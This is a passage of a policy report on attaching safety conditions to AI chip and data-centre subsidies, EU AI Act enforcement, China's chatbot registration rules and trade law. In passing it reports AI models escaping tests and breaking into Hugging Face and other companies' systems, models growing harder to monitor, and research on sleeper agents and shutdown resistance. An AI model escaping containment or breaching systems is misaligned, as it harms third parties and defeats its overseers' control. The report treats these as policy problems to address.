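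Offering energy gives the government more leverage over AI developers than offering money. IFP puts electricity at only about 5% of the cost of owning an AI data centre, but the chips can't run without it, and a new American transmission line takes ten years on average. Developers have much less trouble finding money. Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, about twice the CHIPS Act's fund for factories.

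Buchanan and Collins (2025) propose a similar deal in *The AI Grand Bargain*. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. They want the government to supply power, visas for foreign researchers and help guarding against spies, while companies help the security agencies adopt AI. Firms that do national-security work would have to meet strict standards, as other defence contractors do. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from the government's side of the bargain.

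Neither proposal makes support depend on whether a model is aligned. IFP's conditions address theft, but its reasoning also applies to alignment testing, because testing, like preventing theft, puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do it.

Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, do take this step. They propose special zones for AI research on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start. They don't describe those requirements, but they are more specific about large Pentagon contracts, which they think should oblige developers to spend computing power on four problems:

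- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model;
- shutdown procedures that a model can't get around;
- "sleeper agents", the kind of hidden behaviour that the Pentagon feared in future versions of Claude;
- keeping a model's objectives stable over long periods.

Both men work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and might be paid to do some of this work. They also argue that alignment research makes models more capable, so the country that solves alignment will win the race. If that were true of all alignment research, developers would do it without being told to. Their better argument is that companies neglect problems with no commercial value. A zone's conditions should therefore focus on work such as shutdown tests and leave out the everyday reliability that customers already pay for.

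### Trusted chips and a secure supply

A regulator that relies on a chip to report its own location or software has to trust whoever designed and made it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that governments create demand for tamper-resistant chips through export rules, security standards for data centres and purchases for sensitive government work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests making such hardware a condition of export, so that inspectors could check compliance at the chip, wherever it ended up.

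This argument supports placing conditions on chip designers more than it supports building factories at home. Nvidia is already American. Making its chips in the United States would remove the chance that someone alters them between design and finished product, but the security features would still come from Nvidia. It also wouldn't reassure a foreign buyer who suspects Washington of planting a back door.

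Missing standards are a practical obstacle too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that in many cases nobody has written them for the necessary parts, such as tamper protection suitable for AI chips. If a grant agreement required "tamper-resistant chips" today, the company and the officials would be left to argue over what that meant. The government would do better to pay for a standard to be written before requiring companies to meet it.

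Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to cover the extra cost of building chip factories at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from new AI chips. They report that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion in the next decade. China would suffer less from the loss of supply because it spends the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act on its own chip industry every year. Hendrycks and colleagues attach no safety condition to the funding. They list domestic chipmaking as a response to shifts in economic power, and rely mainly on deterrence to prevent a loss of control over automated AI research.

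Others link domestic supply to oversight. IFP argues that developing the most advanced models in America lets the government oversee the work, and Buchanan and Collins warn that a foreign host could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch". A country that relies on foreign hosts may hesitate to regulate its developers for fear that they will leave. It can be stricter if the chips, power and sites are all at home.

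This argument is plausible for data centres but much less so for factories. A factory in Arizona can ship chips to Abu Dhabi unless export controls prevent it. A secure chip supply also makes strict rules easier to adopt, but it doesn't make anyone adopt them. Most countries couldn't use the argument anyway. The economist Raghuram Rajan (2024) notes that real security would mean producing the designs, wafers, machines and key chemicals domestically, which perhaps only the United States, China and the European Union could manage, and only at tremendous cost.

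### Does more computing power make AI safer?

Some supporters of chip subsidies hope that a lead over China will give American developers time to work on safety. But subsidised chips give everyone who can buy them more power to build dangerous systems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race mathematically to show when each effect is stronger.

In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, p, rises with the computing power spent on it, Xp:

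p = B × Xp^β

Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. It rises with the computing power spent on safety, Xs, and usually falls as performance rises:

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

If cheaper chips let a developer double both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and the developer starts with odds of 4 to 1, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. That chance rises to about 83% if θ is 0.5 and falls to about 77% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when all developers are alike, cheaper computing power reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

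Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. According to the paper, there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. The model therefore can't determine whether chip subsidies are dangerous, but it shows that the answer depends on θ, which subsidy programmes don't measure.

The model also partly supports the idea that a lead gives a developer more time. In the model, a very large subsidy to a single developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy can make the race closer and more dangerous, and helping a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often backfires too. A subsidy for a chip factory is a poor way to create such a lead, because the factory sells to every developer. To apply this result, a government would have to choose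 one company and support it so generously that the others gave up, which is hard to defend in a democracy and wouldn't make a Chinese rival give up.

The formulas also help in judging Rosenblatt and Berg's idea of reserving computing power for alignment. If θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on performance has to multiply its spending on safety by about 2.8 to keep the risk the same. A rule that set aside a fixed share, such as 10%, would therefore let the risk grow with the budget.

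### How conditions can backfire

Critics of the CHIPS Act have already objected to attaching childcare terms to its support for chipmakers. The journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in Reason, called adding unrelated goals to a project "everything-bagel liberalism" and argued that the combined requirements regularly doom projects, even if no single one does. American Compass' *The White House is discrediting its promotion of domestic semiconductor production* argues that such terms also discredit a policy that both parties had supported.

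A defender of the childcare rule, also quoted in Reason, replied that a new factory needs 7,000 to 9,000 workers when almost nobody in the building trades is unemployed. The defender argued that the project will fail if the company can't attract women to the work, so childcare helps to build the factory. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) argues that the CHIPS Act's conditions proved harmless, and that too few conditions can also make a project fail.

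That defence doesn't apply to AI safety standards. Childcare brings workers to the site, but testing a language model for deception doesn't help build a factory. Each condition also needs staff to manage it. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS Everything Bagel Work?*, Mike Schmidt recalls becoming the CHIPS team's first employee about a month after the act passed, with no staff, processes or strategy in place. An office starting from that position would struggle to hire people who understand factory finance and people who can test frontier models at the same time.

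Conditions on chip factories also don't address how companies deploy and contain their models, which is where recent failures happened. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a substantial share of AI's near-term cyber risk to these practices. Running the models that broke into Hugging Face on American-made chips would not have contained them any better.

Safety conditions may lead small developers to give up on the subsidy, while large ones can hire compliance teams. Foreign customers may also turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with monitoring. To address this, LawAI, an institute for AI law and policy, proposes a "Chips for Peace" framework, under which the United States and its allies would refuse chips and data-centre access to states that don't accept shared safety commitments. This works only while the allies control most of the supply, and a Chinese company that made competitive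 chips would weaken it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that chipmakers may prefer a common standard because they could then avoid a separate product line for each country's rules. The paper says "the hard part" is bringing in companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Intel before the rules become compulsory.

### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen stated the worry about mixed goals precisely in the early 1950s. According to his rule, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

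Suppose, for illustration, that each $1 billion in grants adds factory capacity for 10,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips). A government that wants capacity for 50,000 wafers a month has to spend $5 billion. If it also wants 20 model evaluations a year, it can't get them by changing the size of the grants, because the wafer target has already fixed that. It needs something else to adjust, such as a testing budget. If each evaluation costs $2.5 million, a budget of $50 million a year would pay for all 20.

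A safety condition on the grant does not give the government an independent second instrument if the only penalty for skipping the evaluations is losing the grant. The government could then punish the company only by giving up its 50,000 wafers. The company knows this, and can safely assume that officials will want the factory more than the evaluations. Even without a dispute about safety, the government gave up most of its leverage over Intel when it dropped the grant's milestones in exchange for shares. A separate fine would avoid this problem, because officials could impose it and still get the factory.

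Supporters of conditions reply that some goals take fewer resources to pursue together. A Roosevelt Institute report on green industrial policy calls this "multi-solving" and recommends that officials identify the trade-offs between goals before trying to resolve them. Tinbergen's rule gives the minimum number of instruments, but it doesn't address the resources needed to use them. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips can also check how the operator guards model weights, which takes a few extra hours instead of another trip.

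The case for a combined policy depends on how much its goals overlap. Protecting chip designs and preventing tampering fit well with a factory grant, because the same guards, engineers and records serve both. Alignment testing has almost nothing in common with chipmaking and more in common with running a data centre, which has the models and computing time that testers need.

### What a condition costs

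The example here is a one-gigawatt data centre that costs about $40 billion, which is probably low. IFP puts the capital cost at $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, and its power figures work out at 875 watts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. That implies about $51 billion a gigawatt.

Suppose the government requires the developer to fund a $50 million evaluation programme each year. That is 0.125% of the construction cost. If the condition instead delays the finished site by a month, and investors expect a 10% annual return, the delay costs:

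$40 billion × 10% / 12 ≈ $333 million

A year of evaluations therefore costs as much as four or five days of delay. Chips also lose value while they sit unused. If the whole investment lasts only four years, as IFP assumes, a month's delay wastes another $833 million. That overstates the loss, because the building and its power supply will outlast the chips, but it suggests that $333 million is a conservative estimate.

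Delays are much cheaper early on, and when the developer has spent only $2 billion, a month's wait costs about $17 million. Officials should therefore settle the terms of the evaluations before construction and run the tests once there is a model to test. They shouldn't require a completed evaluation before the site can open. If a particular model worries them, they can hold back that model and let the rest of the data centre operate. Biden's order on federal land got this partly right by requiring an agreement to cooperate. IFP considers the order's clean-energy condition worse because new kinds of clean power take longer to build than gas plants.

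Vague terms raise financing costs even if they never delay anything, because investors who can't tell what "adequate safety" will mean in three years will ask for a higher return. An extra half a percentage point on $40 billion is $200 million a year, four times the cost of the evaluations. A published standard with a deadline for the testers would avoid most of that expense, as would a promise that later changes to the standard won't affect the right to operate the building.

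The penalty needs to be large enough to deter violations but small enough that officials would use it. Nobody will believe a threat to close a $40 billion site over a late report. A fine of 1% of the construction cost, or $400 million, is eight times the yearly cost of the evaluations, so complying would be cheaper.

On these figures, a company that builds at this scale can afford the testing, but a start-up with $500 million would spend a tenth of its money on the same programme. A government could avoid this by charging in proportion to computing power, or by paying for the tests itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of companies that build products on another firm's AI, finds a similar trade-off. In the model, audits and fines raise spending on safety without public money but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety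 and profits at the taxpayer's expense.

### Factory, data centre or developer

A government could attach safety conditions to the chip factory, the data centre or the company that develops the model, and the arguments apply quite differently to each.

| Argument | Chip factory | Data centre | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state has something to trade | Yes, but the recipient may train no models | Yes: land, permits and power | Little except government contracts |
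| Verification needs trusted chips | Yes, though the designer matters more | Yes, as a rule on which chips to install | No |
| A home supply allows stricter rules | It provides chips but no oversight | Yes, inspectors can reach the site | Yes, if a law sets the rules |
| A lead buys time for safety | Only if rivals can't buy the chips | Only with very large support for one developer | Only if the developer uses the time for safety |
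| Safety depends on use, not origin | Defeats any condition on models | Mostly met | Met |
| Added goals cause delay | Serious | Serious if tests hold up the opening | Delays a release, not a building |
| Conditions favour incumbents or rivals | Buyers may choose foreign chips | Developers may build abroad | Small developers pay relatively more |
| More computing power speeds up the risk | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, because no computing power is added |

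Conditions on support for a chip factory should cover hardware, since conditions on how AI models behave would be useless there. The factory should have to guard chip designs, prevent tampering and, once a standard exists, make chips with the agreed security features. These conditions should also bind the chip designer, because a factory makes what its customers order.

Data centres are the best place to attach conditions to public support, because the state has something to offer and the operator knows who its tenants are. Operators often rent to developers, so the lease would have to pass the evaluation duty on to the tenant, much as defence contractors pass requirements on to their suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes telling the government about large data centres and frontier training runs in advance, and halting runs that don't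 meet set standards. A lease could include both terms, along with rules for containing models during tests.

A rule for developers has the widest reach because it applies wherever they train their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expresses doubt that market pressure alone will lead developers to accept outside audits, and describes a legal mandate as insurance in case it doesn't. It also acknowledges that a mandate could burden innovators without making anyone much safer. It presents government purchasing as a starting point, where Rosenblatt and Berg would also put their alignment requirements. But the Pentagon contracts they mention are worth at most $200 million each, half a percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so a developer can afford to lose one, and Anthropic chose to risk its own.

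Support for chip factories should therefore depend on hardware security, not the safety of AI models. Support for data centres should come with an evaluation agreement, because it costs little and puts testers where the models are. Neither condition can replace a law that covers every frontier developer, including one that builds on private land with its own gas plant and seeks no government help. Until such a law exists, the state's bargaining power depends on keeping its help scarce. If officials give that help without asking for evaluations, as Trump's data-centre order does, they will have less to offer when they want evaluations later.

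## How do the European Union and China join safety rules to industrial aims?

The American terms described so far bind only companies that want land, chips or contracts from Washington. The European Union and China have safety rules for anyone who offers AI to their public, and both also fund domestic chips and data centres. The EU has put safety in one law and industrial aims in others, while China has one set of official requirements for chatbots that covers both their political content and the reliability of their chip supply.

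### AI as a product

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate products such as lifts and toys. Companies can sell a system throughout the EU if it meets common requirements, and authorities can take it off the market if it doesn't. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and few for most others.

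Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states, as the EU treaties require, and excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act therefore doesn't cover a face-matching program that an intelligence service uses only for national security, but the same program has to comply if the police use it to find burglars.

The exclusion depends on the AI's purpose, not the type of harm, so developers of the most advanced commercial models must still address the risk that someone uses their models to build weapons. A product regulator in Brussels therefore covers much the same subject matter as CAISI and AISI. It has legal powers they lack but no intelligence service of its own, and the EU treaties let member states withhold information when they think disclosure would harm their security.

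### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The Act's duties are too general to test directly, so the EU relies on technical standards to fill in the details. For software that ranks job applicants, the process has five steps:

1. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a method of meeting that duty, which might include how to measure errors for different groups of applicants.
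3. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts a standard, and national standards bodies vote on it.
4. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the document a "harmonised standard".
5. A developer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the product as lawful unless they can show otherwise.

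Developers may use another method, but they must then persuade the authorities that it is good enough. Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed one, such as many medical devices.

The standards weren't ready by 2 August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start. Days before that date, an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force, listed as Regulation 2026/1744 in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This delays the first group by 16 months and the second, originally due in August 2027,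 by 12.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it blamed late standards, missing guidance and member states that hadn't appointed their enforcement authorities. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies. The delay saved developers from paying for methods that the final standards might reject. But it showed that a slow committee can hold up a law, which gives companies on the committee less reason to hurry. The Commission could instead have written its own temporary specifications, which the Act already allowed when standards were late.

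The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A ban can start sooner than a rule that requires an "appropriate" level of something, because nobody has to agree first on how to measure that level.

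### The code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own chapter in the Act. Their developers must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the American diffusion framework would have controlled model weights. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

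No harmonised standard exists for these duties, so outside experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but not the stronger presumption of conformity. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

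The safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. If a model helped a novice grow a pathogen in 12 of 100 attempts, as in the hypothetical example at the start, the Commission would first compare that score with the company's own limit. It could challenge a lax limit, but it would have no published number to cite.

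### The first use of the powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict access to the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

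In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

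Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The two American companies had briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the most useful disclosures came before the Commission had these powers, though the companies may have made them because they knew the powers were coming.

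The case also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts the exclusion but argues that the Act applies once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

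The official's reading is sensible as policy, but the exclusion contains nothing about effects on the market. Two other arguments may be safer. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model inside another company's live systems is plainly in the real world, even if nobody meant to put it there. The second is that both companies signed the code, which commits them to managing risks during development as well as after release.

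In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

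Fining an American developer would carry a trade risk. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for large digital platforms, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". That risk is a reason for the Commission to document its case carefully, but if it never imposes a penalty, a company could reasonably conclude that the Act only requires it to answer letters.

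### European chips and clouds

The EU's industrial laws have their own criteria. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, states that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", which the new law would cover. Three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

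Public bodies would have to buy cloud services that meet one of four sovereignty levels. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires proof of independence from other countries. Level 3 adds European ownership, control and staff, and level 4 adds control over the whole supply chain. The Commission could let providers from a trusted foreign country qualify for level 3, but only if that country can't force them to disrupt their service. The United States would find that condition hard to meet, as its directive against Anthropic showed nine days later.

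A provider could declare its own compliance with level 1. For the higher levels, it would need an independent audit, with a yearly review. The auditor could not have other recent business with the provider or charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules for outside checking are stricter than those the EU applies to most claims about whether a frontier model is safe.

The proposal also rewards the use of European hardware. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would give points for European technology, and the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120. A data centre could win "strategic project" status by meeting two of five criteria, none of which depends on how the models in it behave. The criteria are support for public services, sustainability or innovation, help for the electricity grid, use of European chips, and relief of a local shortage of computing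 power.

The EU's chip policy also joins security rules to industrial aims. The 2023 Chips Act was meant to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but the share is still below 10%, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The replacement law proposed in June would support a plant for AI chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. According to the memorandum introducing the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal would let public buyers consider security of supply alongside price, and the Commission plans a cybersecurity assessment of chips for critical sectors.

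Neither proposal is law yet, so legislators could still add an evaluation clause for large data centres. The EU needs such a clause less than the United States does, because its AI Act already covers developers whether or not they receive support.

### Registration in China

China has no general AI law. Its main safety rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry. The measures give equal weight to development and security (*anquan*, which also means safety), and they encourage companies to use "secure and trustworthy" chips.

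A company has to register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. It assesses its own service and sends the regulator's provincial office the results, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. Officials also test the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. An app that only connects to a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Companies that use a model only for research or internal work are exempt.

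The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, defined what the assessment should cover. Its February 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The first group includes inciting subversion of the state and damaging the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. The document sets these minimum tests:

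| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The model has to answer questions that include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't avoid political trouble by making the model refuse to discuss China, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

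These are numerical thresholds, which the EU's code lacks, but they measure something different from the tests at AISI or CAISI. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, which would be a terrible result if the questions were about nerve agents. The committee also doesn't set a pass mark for resisting determined attackers. That helps to explain how DeepSeek could run a registered service in China even though one of its models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test. CAISI tested the downloadable model, while the Chinese rules apply to the public service with its filters.

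A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use it to judge registrations. In practice it works much like a European harmonised standard, except that the regulator checks the service before release.

The committee covers the gravest risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, separates risks inherent in the technology from those that come from its use, and pairs both with technical and managerial measures. The second, a year later, gives more attention to loss of control, misuse of open-weight models, and knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Chinese officials evidently take these dangers seriously, but the framework isn't binding and sets no pass mark comparable to the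 one for socialist values.

### Chinese chips for Chinese data centres

TC260's 2024 document also tells companies to assess the supply chain for their chips and software, especially whether the supply is continuous and stable, and recommends chips that can verify their own software when they start. The supply-chain assessment is an industrial aim in a safety document, because an American export ban can stop a Chinese company from buying chips but doesn't make its chatbot less safe.

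The government has stronger tools for this purpose. Shanghai set a target that domestic chips should provide more than half of the computing power in its AI data centres by 2025. Press reports in November 2025 described a national order requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case about sites further along. Beijing hasn't published the order, so its exact scope is uncertain. Some provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, which need more power for the same work.

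Together with the back-door complaint against Nvidia, these measures give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. They also push Chinese developers toward chips that perform worse. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, ran into technical failures, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law put both aims in a single article from January 2026. The state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, and will also improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The EU and China compare as follows:

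| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the safety rules | Health, safety and fundamental rights in a single market | Political control and social order, consumer protection, and growth of the industry |
| Legal force | Binding act; voluntary standards and code | Binding measures; recommended standards that officials apply |
| Testing | Mostly by the developer; the Commission can evaluate models | By the developer, then by officials before public release |
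| Weapons and loss of control | Binding duties for the most advanced models | Non-binding framework |
| Link to chip policy | Separate laws with separate criteria | Chip supply is part of the safety assessment; domestic chips in state-funded data centres |

The European separation is less complete than it appears in the table, because Virkkunen is responsible for both technology sovereignty and enforcement of the AI Act. Still, a European company can't pass the safety tests by buying European chips. Chinese officials see a service before the public does, which is the advantage of their system. Its weakness is that the same officials must divide their attention between political obedience and physical danger, and there is a pass mark only for political obedience.

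### When is a safety standard a trade barrier?

Any safety standard raises costs for foreign sellers, so World Trade Organization (WTO) law doesn't ask whether it restricts trade at all. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to compulsory rules about a product's characteristics. Such a rule has to meet three main conditions:

- It must not treat imports worse than similar products from home or from other countries.
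- It must pursue a legitimate objective, such as human safety or national security, and restrict trade no more than that objective requires, given the risks of leaving it unmet.
- It must use relevant international standards as its basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate.

A dispute about cigarettes shows how the first condition works. In 2009 the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but still allowed menthol ones, which were mostly American. Both flavours attract young smokers. In 2012 the WTO's judges accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the ban discriminated against Indonesia.

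The AI Act would probably meet the first two conditions, since Mistral faces the same duties as OpenAI. It is less certain to meet the third, because the EU is writing its own standards when international ones already exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI. The EU has a fair reason to do so, since a standard for managing a company's risks doesn't establish that a product respects people's rights. China's content rules apply to Chinese companies too, but one could argue that their ban on damaging the country's image goes further than public order requires.

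The rule on chips in state-funded data centres openly discriminates by origin. It may still be legal, because the WTO's ordinary rules exempt goods that governments buy for their own use. China has also never joined the separate agreement that opens government purchasing to foreign bidders. The exemption would be harder to use if a data centre sold its computing power commercially.

The EU has joined that agreement, so its cloud proposal relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. Global Trade Alert (2026), which monitors trade policy, rates three measures in the Chips Act 2.0 proposal, including an incentive to use local content, as "likely harmful" to foreign sellers. The EU could best defend its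 cloud rules with evidence that a tax office needs the level of sovereignty they require.

The law on technical barriers has two large limitations. First, it covers goods, such as a medical scanner with AI inside, but a chatbot on a foreign server is probably a service, which falls under a different agreement with looser rules on technical standards. Second, the WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal system, but the United States hasn't.

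### Who writes the standards, and who wants them

Companies can shape a standard long before any trade dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including American ones such as Microsoft and IBM, and 9% represented civil society. A large industry share is natural because industry engineers know how the systems work, but they are also helping to decide how much testing their employers must pay for. The American members are evidence that Europe isn't writing its standards to keep American companies out. A small European company that can't spare an engineer for years of meetings may have more reason to object than they do.

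In China the internet regulator has far more influence over TC260, although companies help to draft its documents. The committee has admitted foreign companies to some working groups since 2016. They can comment on technical details, but they probably cannot negotiate political matters such as the definition of core socialist values.

A standard helps exporters when foreign buyers care about what it tests. If a hospital in Brazil trusts European certification of an AI scanner, a company that already has the certificate avoids a second round of testing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls a related process the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too large to leave and making a separate product for it costs too much. This has happened with privacy and chemicals rules. It is harder with AI because the standards are still unfinished and developers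 can often switch a feature off in Europe without redesigning the model.

Passing China's test for political content has little value to the same hospital, and may count against a product. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Chinese models have sold abroad because they are cheap and open. An exporter would gain much more from a Chinese certificate for resistance to hijacking, issued by testers whom foreign buyers could check, than it now gains from registration.

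## What can countries without frontier laboratories control?

The EU can set terms for foreign developers because they want its customers, and China has developers of its own. Most governments have neither advantage. They rely on AI systems that another state can cut off, as the June 2026 directive showed. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such countries can control much of how they use AI, but can't realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

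By the usual estimate, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Epoch AI cautions that its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and it has since retired the dataset. But it thought the overall distribution was still representative, and an error of several points wouldn't bring a third country close to the leaders.

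The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to build AI capability at home and reduce foreign dependence. The first edition, in April, listed 139 projects, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors. The August update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184. About 59% of them build infrastructure such as data centres, 32% build models and 9% build datasets.

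Woodward and Rogoyski cite the April finding that about 70% of projects had a foreign partner. By August the share had fallen to 63%, and four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company. The fall may overstate the gain in independence, because the index can count only the partners that projects disclose. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

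### Layers of control

Countries have the least control over chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any project outside China doing without American technology in the near term, and Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some bargaining power because each carries out its own steps in chip production.

A country can own its data centres and decide who uses them. CNAS points out that a government which moves from an American cloud to its own data centre still depends on the United States if the chips are American. That dependence is less urgent, because Washington can cut off a cloud service in days, whereas installed chips would keep working until they wore out even if Washington refused to sell more. This would change if Congress adopted a licensing scheme like the one Foster plans.

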